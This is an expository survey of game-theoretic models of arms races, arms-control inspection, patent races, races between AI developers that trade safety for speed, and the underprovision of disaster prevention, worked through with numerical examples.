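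Powell added that the expense of deterrence can itself cause a war. If a state must spend 5 a year on deterrence for ever and its discount factor is 0.9, the present value of that spending is 50. A war that would cost it 30 on average and remove the threat for good would be cheaper.

Deterrence is also hard to keep steady when states choose their arms without seeing each other's choice. If both are unarmed, one can gain by arming and attacking. If the other expects this, it buys enough arms to deter an attack, and the would-be attacker has wasted its money. But if the would-be attacker then decides not to arm, the other no longer needs its deterrent. In the model in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009), states vary their arms unpredictably when war is neither very cheap nor very expensive, and a well-armed state sometimes meets a weak one and attacks.

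### When inspection is dangerous

Coe and Vaynman objected that most theories of this kind predict arming only because they assume states cannot agree to inspections. A government cannot easily prove its resolve, but it can let its rival's inspectors verify that it is not building missiles. With enough inspection, neither side would need to trust the other.

In the model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each period A either acts against B (by war, sanctions or its own build-up) or offers terms for settling their dispute. B decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the terms and whether to try to arm. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B has admitted monitors. But monitors may also learn things that would help A in a conflict.

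Without a deal, B arms, and it keeps the monitors out only to protect its position in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that this secrecy doesn't hide B's intentions, since A already knows that B is arming.

Under a deal, B agrees not to arm and A gives it better terms, which A withdraws if it learns that B has cheated. The two can make such a deal without monitors if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

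*S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding a race or war, and *G* is how much better off B would be with new arms than under punishment. The right-hand side is what B expects to gain by cheating. The left-hand side is the most that A can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that A learns of B's attempt, either because it succeeds or because A detects it.

For example, suppose the issues in dispute are worth 100 over time, and without a deal A and B would end in a conflict worth 72 to A and 20 to B. A deal saves the remaining 8. New arms would raise the value of conflict to B from 20 to 60. If an attempt to acquire them costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, and δ is 0.9, B expects to gain 2.6 by cheating. A deal is possible if A can detect at least 29% of failed attempts. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, A must detect at least 83% of failed attempts.

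If A's spies and satellites cannot do this, B has to let monitors in. A will then keep to the deal only if it gets at least as much as it could by attacking with what it has learned. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, B could get about 23 by expelling the monitors and starting to arm, so it needs at least that much from the deal. The deal can satisfy both only if attacking is worth no more than about 77 to A.

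Suppose A can detect 10% of failed attempts on its own, and each further ten percentage points shifts one unit of the expected result of a conflict from B to A. Any detection rate between about 32% and 61% then supports a deal. If every ten points shifts three units instead, A needs a rate of at least 43%, but above 27% it would rather attack than keep the agreement. No level of inspection can then support a deal, so the two sides lose the 8 they could have saved.

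Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If monitors learned nothing of military use, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The amount of monitoring needed also depends on the terms of the deal. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden bombs matter less when the other side has a hundred. A ban on producing the material for bombs is easier to check than a ban on assembling them, because the production plants are large and few, while assembly could happen at many military bases.

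### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to the trade-off between transparency and security. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, so only very intrusive inspections could have reassured Washington. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the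 regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's resistance as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. Their evidence explains Iraq's behaviour better than it supports this conclusion, which holds only if Washington would have settled for disarmament. Washington might not have done so, since it was already working to remove Saddam.

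Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of one soon enough without inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces required inspection on the ground. The Allies had shown in Germany after 1919 that such inspection could work. But Britain did not want others to see how far its stocks of war material had dwindled. In particular, it feared that France would stop believing the promise Britain had made at Locarno in 1925 to defend France against Germany. This case fits the model only loosely, because part of the harm from inspections would have come from France losing confidence in Britain, rather than from an enemy gaining an advantage.

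A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided that it could not accept them itself. The two sides reached an agreement in 1987, after American officials devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. A government can therefore misjudge how dangerous inspection is, or its armed forces can exaggerate the danger for their own reasons.

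The races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure covers all the spending in those races, so it does not show how much resulted from a fear of inspection.

### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the change. Missiles and space rockets had also become easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both, so finding a site did not reveal its purpose. By the early 1970s, many missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known centres.

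Space weapons became harder to tell apart from other spacecraft over the same period. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. Satellites had also become part of navigation, intelligence, targeting and commerce, so inspectors might learn about much more than weapons. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The first round had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the worse relations that followed the invasion cannot fully explain the failures.

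States can manage the difficulty of telling military from civilian uses, or the risk that inspectors will learn other military secrets, if they face only one of them. The same plants can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs, so nuclear agreements need inspectors. But these plants are separate from the rest of a country's forces, so inspectors learn little there about its army or air force. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, not that they would expose the country's defences. Inspectors in a naval shipyard could learn a lot about other ships, but warships are so easy to recognise that states could limit them without inspections.

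Drones and cyber weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian technology and are built into many other activities, and military artificial intelligence is likely to present the same problem. It may be possible to tell what a system is for only by examining its inner workings, which may also reveal how other military systems or commercial products work.

### When rivals do sign

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The count includes terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, such as the Treaty of Versailles. She argues that agreements become more likely when a new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest makes a state's future policy harder to predict.

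How states respond to new uncertainty about a rival's intentions depends on what they believed before. States that had trusted the rival and relied on informal restraint may hedge by writing the terms down and adding some light reporting. States that had expected the rival to cheat may now risk a deal, but only with intrusive monitoring. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal meant for American policy. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December.

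In Baliga and Sjostrom's model, uncertainty about a rival spreads arming. Uncertainty can also lead to treaties, and the reason may be that it sometimes comes with more hope. A state that was 90% sure its rival would cheat and is now only 60% sure is less certain, but it is also more hopeful that a deal would work. New agreements don't always mean fewer weapons. States that hedge do so because their trust has fallen, and the agreements they sign may only record restraint they were already practising.

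### Better sensors and rivals that want to compete

Technology has eased the trade-off before. Coe and Vaynman suspect that satellites and electronic eavesdropping help explain why states made most of their arms control agreements in the later 20th century. A sensor that reveals only whether a weapon is banned eases the trade-off further, because it gives A the evidence it needs without exposing B's other secrets. A neutral inspector could do the same if both sides trusted it not to leak. But new weapons can be harder to monitor. Satellites that could count silos were much less useful for counting missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night.

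Even perfect detection would not remove every danger. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state that detects cheating immediately is no worse off than it would have been without a deal, however slowly it can respond. This is true in their model, where A does not give up any weapons. A real government that had scrapped weapons or closed factories under the agreement would begin its response from a weaker position than if it had made no deal.

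Some governments may also want superiority more than restraint. Coe and Vaynman reply that such a government should still want its superiority as cheaply as possible, like the state that accepted 57 instead of racing for 60. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on conditions that are hard to meet. The two rivals have to agree on who would win the race, although each has reason to exaggerate its prospects. The weaker one has to concede something that will not strengthen the other in the next dispute. And the people who decide have to bear the cost of arming, which officials who buy weapons to help an industry may not.

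In the 1930s, Britain and France made repeated concessions to Hitler, hoping to find out what would satisfy him. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell points out that Britain had become more certain about what Hitler wanted, and that this made it more willing to fight.

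## Models of races between firms

Firms racing to invent something have a reason to hurry even without fear, because often only the first to finish is paid. Patents are the standard example. In the late 1970s economists began to model patent races, partly to find out whether rivalry makes firms spend too much on research.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, supposed that several identical firms each pay a lump sum for research at the outset. A larger sum buys a better chance of success at every later moment, and the first firm to succeed takes the prize. For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, the discount rate is 10% a year, and the chance of success grows with the square root of spending, so that 12.5 buys a 10% chance per year. A firm without rivals would then spend 12.5 and succeed after ten years on average. Two rivals would spend about 11 each, and one of them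 would succeed after a little over five years on average. If they agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would spend only about 6 each. Without an agreement they overspend, because each firm's research lowers the other's chance of winning and neither takes that loss into account.

Loury also found that too many firms enter the race. A new firm enters whenever it expects a profit, but much of that profit comes from prizes that others would have won without it. Both results assume that an invention is worth no more to society than to its inventor. Gilbert notes in a review of research on competition and innovation that it is usually worth more. A race that wastes the firms' money may therefore still produce too little research for society.

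### Why laggards give up

In Loury's model, and in a similar one that Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1980, past research does not improve a firm's present chance of discovery, so no firm can pull ahead and none has a reason to give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, instead lets the chance of discovery grow with experience. Research loses money at first and becomes profitable later. The prize is large enough to support one firm but not two, and one firm starts slightly earlier.

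If both firms keep going, the one that started first will also be the first to reach the point where it can expect to break even against an active rival. From then on it will stay, and the follower, still expecting a loss, will have to leave. The follower can foresee this, so it leaves at once to save its money, even if the leader's head start is tiny and luck might still have given the follower the discovery. This changes if the follower can jump ahead, for instance by making a preliminary invention first or by speeding up before the leader notices. Firms then compete hard while they are nearly level, and the laggard drops out only when the gap is wide.

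Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Whether a firm can do this depends on its distance from the finish and, as Vickers (1985) explains in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how good it is at research. When luck plays a part, the laggard may stay in the race but try less hard. In the model in Harris and Vickers (1987), *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader tries harder than the laggard, and both try harder as the gap narrows. Players in a laboratory experiment by Kassab and Xie (2025), *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, also tried hardest when tied.

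Real laggards do not always behave this way. In 1998 Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The project sped up and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera, which had started behind, still finished a draft in 2000. Doraszelski (2003) argued that existing models could not explain this pattern.

In all of these models, a firm can lose no more than the money it spent. A laggard that gives up is therefore safe from whatever the winner does next, which would not be true if the winner's invention could cause a disaster for everyone.

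### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful artificial intelligence, in which the winner's AI may cause a disaster. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

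Suppose there are *n* teams, and none knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, where *e* is the level of enmity. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. More teams and more enmity both lower *s*. A higher *μ* raises it, because cutting corners then helps a team less relative to being capable.

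The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when capability varies between 0 and 2.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

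Knowledge of teams' relative capabilities is dangerous here because it leads them to cut safety. A team that learns it is weak does so to make up the difference, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to do so to stay in front.

However, more teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability. With a maximum capability of 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to come first among five. Sharing information can also lower the risk when capability matters little and enmity is low. With maximum capability and enmity both at 0.5, two teams have a 67% chance of disaster if they know each other's capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own.

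Each team in this model chooses its safety level once. It may know how capable a rival is, but it can't respond to the rival slowing down by slowing down too, or threaten to speed up if the rival does. The finding that information is harmful therefore applies to information about a rival's capabilities. Being able to observe a rival's conduct may have the opposite effect, as quick detection of cheating made restraint easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

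### Developing no faster than safety allows

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe and respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past development. A safety threshold, which represents factors such as the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

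Development is safe while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard may rise with the distance above the threshold. If both firms develop at full speed, that distance keeps growing, because *g* is less than 1. If they develop at speed *g* instead, they can keep level with the threshold without any risk. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing.

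Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *a* and shrinks with its rival's at a rate *b*. Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.3, *g* is 0.5, firms discount the future at a rate of 0.25 a year, and the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. If both firms race, profits grow at *a* − *b*, or 0.2 a year. If both pace, profits grow *g* times as fast, or 0.1 a year. An income that starts at 1 a year is worth 1/(discount rate + hazard − growth rate). Joint pacing, with no hazard, is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.1), or about 6.7, to each firm, and joint racing is worth 1/(0.05 + λ). Both firms prefer joint pacing once λ is above 0.1. In general, the cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down.

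Below that cutoff, permanent pacing is impossible. A firm that starts level and races gets at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does, because the rival can't overtake it and increase the hazard. At a hazard of 0.05, the joint-racing payoff is 10, so neither firm would accept 6.7.

Above the cutoff, both firms prefer pacing to joint racing, but pacing is an equilibrium only if each firm would see the other break away and speed up in response. At a hazard of 0.15, pacing is worth 6.7 to each firm and joint racing 5. If one firm were certain to keep pacing, the other could break away at full speed and its profit would grow at 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.35 a year. The breakaway would then be worth 1/(0.25 + 0.15 − 0.35), or 20. If the rival speeds up instead, the firm that broke away gets only 5, less than the 6.7 it would have had from pacing. The response is believable because the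 follower cannot remove the hazard by staying slow once another firm has created it.

Racing is also an equilibrium, for the same reason. If a firm is level with a rival that is certain to race, slowing down would reduce its profit without making it safer, because the rival's capability alone would determine the hazard. With these numbers, both outcomes are possible when the hazard is between 0.1 and 0.25, and the firms are in a stag hunt.

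The upper limit of 0.25 is (1 − *g*)*a*, the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down alone. When the hazard is above this limit, a firm that is slightly ahead and at the safety threshold prefers pacing to racing, even against a rival that never slows down, because it stays safe until the rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh require a strategy to be a firm's best reply from every position, including those where one firm leads, so above the limit pacing qualifies but racing regardless does not. In a version where development is hidden for a while, they require only that neither firm could gain by changing its plan at the start, and mutual racing then remains an equilibrium at any hazard.

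Faster safety progress lowers both limits. If *g* were 0.8, they would be 0.04 and 0.1, because the firms would give up much less growth by pacing. Starting late raises the limits, because firms already above the threshold must pause until safety catches up, and they face the hazard while they wait. At a hazard of 0.15, waiting is worthwhile only if safety can catch up within about 1.3 years. If it would take longer, both firms prefer to keep racing, although they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

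### Hidden progress and society's interest

AI companies often have stronger systems in-house than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag during which a firm's new capability is invisible to its rival and produces neither profit nor risk. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that its rival will never close. At a hazard of 0.15, secret racing becomes worthwhile when the lag exceeds about 2.4 years, and pacing breaks down. At 0.2 the threshold is about 5.9 years, and at 0.25 or more pacing can continue however long the lag. A firm may therefore gain by letting an outside evaluator report on its unreleased systems, since this removes the rival's reason to suspect it of racing in secret. But the assumption that unreleased systems are harmless is doubtful. If they could cause a disaster before release, racing in secret would be riskier for the firm as well as for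 everyone else.

The firms' cutoff of 0.1 differs from society's because a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the wider harm. At a hazard of 0.05, the two firms together expect 20 times one firm's current yearly profit from racing and 13.3 times from pacing. Racing also carries a discounted probability of disaster of 0.05/(0.25 + 0.05), or one in six. If a disaster would harm everyone else by more than 40 times one firm's current yearly profit, racing is worse for society even though both firms prefer it. Counting customers' gains from faster progress, which the firms' profits also leave out, would raise that threshold.

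Cooperation between firms can also be riskier than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the hazard is in the middle range and firms are patient enough, as in this example, some equilibria leave both firms better off than pacing does. In these equilibria, the firms take long turns at risky development, and each lets the other profit from a lead because it expects its own turn later. An agreement that suits both firms may therefore expose the public to a disaster that pacing would have avoided.

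Two features of the model affect whether firms race or hold back, but their overall effect is hard to judge. Development costs nothing, so a firm that falls behind never gives up, whereas in a patent race it would. Safety also improves at a fixed speed, so firms can wait for it but cannot pay for faster progress.

### Stopping for good

Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modelled firms that can stop but never restart. In the model, advancing the technology creates the danger, as if disaster would strike at some unknown level of development, so the world is safe once both firms have stopped. When risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, each firm continues whatever its rival does. Later, each would stop if the other did.

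If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which it would stop if it believed its rival was about to stop too. A firm at that point knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone. If each firm learns only after a long delay that the other has stopped, this reasoning fails, and two rational firms may race until disaster is certain. Even with a shorter delay, each firm would prefer to stop second.

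If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can do harm before it helps. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so a firm that would have stopped unconditionally now waits, and so does its rival. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

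### When the size of the disaster cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion with a simpler model. Two rivals are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). The first to deploy takes nearly everything if its system is safe, but both are ruined if it is not.

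Suppose two firms are racing to deploy a system that, if safe, is worth 100 to the first to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each firm loses 500. Deploying first is worth 80 − 100 − 10, or −30 on average. Letting the rival deploy is worth −100, because the risk is the same and the firm gains nothing if the system is safe. Each firm therefore rushes to deploy first, even though it expects to lose 30 by doing so.

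The expected cost of the disaster, 100, appears in both figures, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Each side therefore wants to be first once the prize exceeds 12.5, however bad the disaster would be. Deployment is worth more than nothing only if the prize exceeds 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. Raising the cost of the disaster from 500 to 5,000 would widen this region, because the upper end would rise to about 1,260 while the lower end stayed at 12.5.

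Firms are in an even worse position when each thinks it is more careful than its rival. If a firm puts the chance of disaster at 20% for its own system and 30% for its rival's, it gains another 50 in avoided risk by going first. That gain is larger if the firm fears a disaster more, so its fear gives it a reason to hurry.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If the loser were guaranteed about 48% of the prize in the original example, neither side would want to deploy before it was worthwhile for both together. A forfeitable deposit of twice the cost of the disaster would have the same effect, but Tan concedes that nobody could post that much if the disaster were global ruin.

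The model compares deploying first with deploying second and leaves out the case in which neither side deploys, which is worth 0 to both and so is better than −30. Tan justifies this by treating the race as already under way and the rival's acceleration as given. If a side is instead unsure what its rival will do, the game is a stag hunt and the size of the disaster matters again. In the example, a side that is sure it can deploy first should do so only if it thinks its rival is more than 30% likely to deploy if it holds back. If the disaster would mean a loss of 5,000, that threshold rises to 93%.

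### The case for a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead two states to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In their model, each state chooses once between racing and pausing. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, which they base on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if a pausing state wins. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the loss from a catastrophe on the same scale.

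Suppose two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything. At the level of technological uncertainty in Roussel and colleagues' main example, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. If both pause, each expects a payoff of 0.5. If one races instead, it expects 0.69 minus 0.12*C*, so it does better to pause once *C* exceeds about 1.6. Mutual pausing is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual racing until *C* reaches about 8.9, when a state does better to pause even if its rival races. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

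When rivals are unequal, one can pause while the other races, an outcome that none of the symmetrical models allows. If one state would win 88% of the time on equal terms and *C* is 3, the leader pauses whatever the other does, because it will probably win anyway and prefers to win safely. The laggard races because cutting corners is its only good chance of winning. This makes the laggard the more dangerous of the two, whereas in a patent race it gives up.

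The optimism depends on how the model defines a pause. A state that pauses keeps developing superintelligence, but more slowly and carefully, and in the equal case it still wins 18% of the time against a rival that cuts corners. Pausing alone therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, which can justify it if *C* is high enough. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe. A real moratorium would offer neither the chance of winning nor the guarantee of safety.

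If a pausing state could never win, a state with a racing rival would face a 15% chance of catastrophe whether or not it paused. *C* would then cancel out, as the loss from disaster does in Tan's model, and no catastrophe would be bad enough to make a state pause alone. Mutual pausing would still be an equilibrium once *C* was above about 2.3, because a state that broke it would create a risk that did not exist before. The two papers differ mainly in what they assume about the rival. In Tan's model it will go ahead regardless, and in the other it may hold back. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes both possibilities, since a firm cannot make itself safer by slowing down if its rival is bound to race, but two firms can both slow down if each can see the other break away and respond in time.

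Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes as signs that states see the cost of losing control as rising. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government puts *C* at 1, 2 or 9. In the middle range, even a government that fears catastrophe will race if it expects its rival to.

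## Models of why prevention is underfunded

Governments also spend too little on prevention when no rival is gaining on them. Suppose 20 states face a 50% risk of a disaster that would cost each of them 100. Each state can buy a measure that costs 10 and cuts the risk by two percentage points, which is worth 2 to each state and 40 to all of them together. No state will spend 10 to gain 2, so none buys the measure, even though its total benefit is four times its cost. If every state bought one, the risk would fall by 40 points and each would be better off by 30.

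The states in this example agree about the danger, and none is short-sighted. A state has reason to buy the measure alone only if its own loss would exceed 500, so telling the states more about the disaster would help only if they had badly underestimated it. Adding states makes the measure more valuable to the group but gives no state more reason to pay for it.

### Total effort, weakest effort and best effort

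In this example, each state's spending adds to a total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had traditionally assumed that public goods work this way, although many follow other rules. Everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides under a weakest-link rule, and as much as the largest provides under a best-shot rule.

In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) applied such distinctions to goods that benefit the whole world. Limiting climate change depends on the combined efforts of all states. Eradicating polio depends on the states that do least, since the virus can spread again from any country where it survives. One capable state could deflect an asteroid for everybody.

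The table shows how the rule changes a state's incentives if a contribution costs 10 and full success cuts the risk by 40 points.

| | What a state gains by paying 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Total effort counts** | 2, whatever the others do | Nobody pays |
| **Weakest effort counts** | 40 if the other 19 all pay, otherwise nothing | All pay, or nobody does |
| **Best effort counts** | 40 if nobody else pays, otherwise nothing | One state pays, but each would rather it were another |

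The weakest-link case is a stag hunt with 20 players. A state should pay if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that all the others will. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to pay, each must be at least about 93% likely to do so. With only two states, a 25% chance that the other pays would be enough.

One state with little at stake can also make prevention fail. If a state would lose only 20 in the disaster, success is worth 8 to it, so it will refuse to contribute 10. The other 19 then lose 40 each, although they could easily cover the shortfall of 2. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg studied weakest-link goods when each participant knows only its own cost of contributing. They found several equilibria, and even the best was inefficient.

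The best-shot case resembles the game of chicken. Each state would rather act than see nobody act, but would most like another state to act. If they can't agree on who should, each may hold back in the hope that another will. In the equilibrium where all 20 states use the same strategy, each acts with a probability of about 7%, and there is a 23% chance that nobody does. With two states, that chance is 6%.

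Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free-riding to be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule. When one state deflects an asteroid, the other 19 pay nothing. The state that acts also has no reason to buy more protection than is worthwhile for itself alone. A second mission that cost 20 and cut the risk by another five percentage points would be worth 100 to the group but only 5 to the state paying for it.

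Many safeguards fall between these cases. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) covers "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest effort matters most but larger efforts elsewhere still help. Disease control is often like this, since a country that contains its own outbreaks does some good even if its neighbour fails to contain its own.

Barrett also discusses mutual restraint, where states have to agree on what not to do. Restraint over a very dangerous technology can be a weakest-link good, because one state that goes ahead may cause a disaster for everyone.

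### When others can undo a firm's protection

Firms face a similar problem when one firm's carelessness can harm another that has protected itself. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) modelled two airlines deciding whether to screen their passengers' checked bags. An airline that does not screen has a probability *p* of losing a plane to a bomb in one of these bags. There is no time to check bags transferred between airlines, so each airline also faces a probability *q* of receiving a bomb in a transferred bag if the other does not screen. Screening costs *c*. A bombing costs *L*, and a second bombing would add no damage.

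If the other airline screens, an airline can pay *c* and be safe, or save the money and expect to lose *pL*. It should screen if *c* < *pL*. If the other airline does not screen, transferred bombs can still get through. Screening then costs *c* + *qL* on average, and not screening costs *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*. Screening is worthwhile if

c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL,

which simplifies to *c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. The limit is lower because screening is wasted whenever a transferred bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway.

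In Kunreuther and Heal's example, *p* is 20%, *q* is 10% and *L* is 1,000, so the two limits are 200 and 180. If screening costs 185, each airline will screen if the other does, but not otherwise. There are then two equilibria. Either both airlines screen, at an average cost of 185 each, or neither does, at an average cost of 280 each. If screening costs 220, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Neither airline would screen even if the other did, although both would rather pay 220 than expect to lose 280.

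The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988 was in a bag that came from Malta. The bag passed through Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. Fourteen years later, when Kunreuther and Heal were writing, El Al was still the only airline that screened bags transferred from other airlines.

A few firms can sometimes tip the rest into protecting themselves. Suppose there are ten airlines, screening costs 185, and a transferred bag is equally likely to go to any of the other nine. When nobody screens, an airline would pay at most about 181, so nobody starts. Once three airlines screen, the most the others would pay rises to about 187, and all seven follow. The first three must act together, because one or two would not be enough. Heal and Kunreuther (2007) found in *Modeling interdependent risks* that starting with the smallest group able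 to tip the others is the cheapest way to do it.

If firms' costs differ, a single firm that screens may be enough to get others to screen. With two airlines, one whose screening costs 175 will screen whatever its rival does, and a rival whose screening costs 195 will then screen too. This resembles Baliga and Sjostrom's model, in which a few committed armers lead everyone to arm, except that here the effect is more screening.

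These incentives become much weaker when harm can spread. A bomb explodes only once, so having more airlines makes little difference to what each will pay, but a computer virus can spread from any unprotected machine to all the others on a network. With the same *p*, *q* and *L*, the most an owner would pay for protection when nobody else has any is 180 on a network of two computers, about 77 on a network of ten and about 1 on a network of fifty. A laboratory accident that starts a pandemic is more like a computer virus, so a country that makes its own laboratories safer may gain little if many others do not.

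Tipping also requires that one party's protection make the others' protection more worthwhile. Vaccination can do the opposite, because each person who gets vaccinated reduces the danger to the rest, and so their reason to get vaccinated. If a disease spreads only between people and the vaccine works perfectly, universal vaccination can't be an equilibrium, because the last unvaccinated person would have no one to catch the disease from.

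### Why leaders get little credit for prevention

The models so far treat each state or firm as a single decision maker. But in a democracy, a leader who wants to stay in office decides how much to spend on prevention, and voters decide whether to keep the leader. When prevention works, voters have little evidence that it did. If the chance of a flood is 2% a year, a town with no defences has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. Voters can therefore learn very little from ten dry years about whether a town's defences are any good.

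*Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) models a policymaker whose ability and actions are hidden from the people who can dismiss him. Those people judge his ability by results. If a crisis is rare enough, he neglects to prepare for it, even when it could be catastrophic, and instead works on things that improve results in normal times.

For example, a leader might have to choose between preventing a possible crisis that would cost the public 5,000 and working on a project worth 20 that voters will notice. The project would raise his chance of re-election from 50% to 60%, but a crisis would end his career. The public would prefer prevention if the chance of a crisis is above 0.4%, but the leader would prefer it only above about 17%. With a 2% chance of a crisis, he has a 59% chance of re-election if he chooses the project and a 50% chance if he chooses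 prevention.

Prevention may remain underfunded even when voters can see the spending, because they may be unable to tell prevention from waste. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models politicians whose motives voters cannot observe. Fully rational voters in the model are certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

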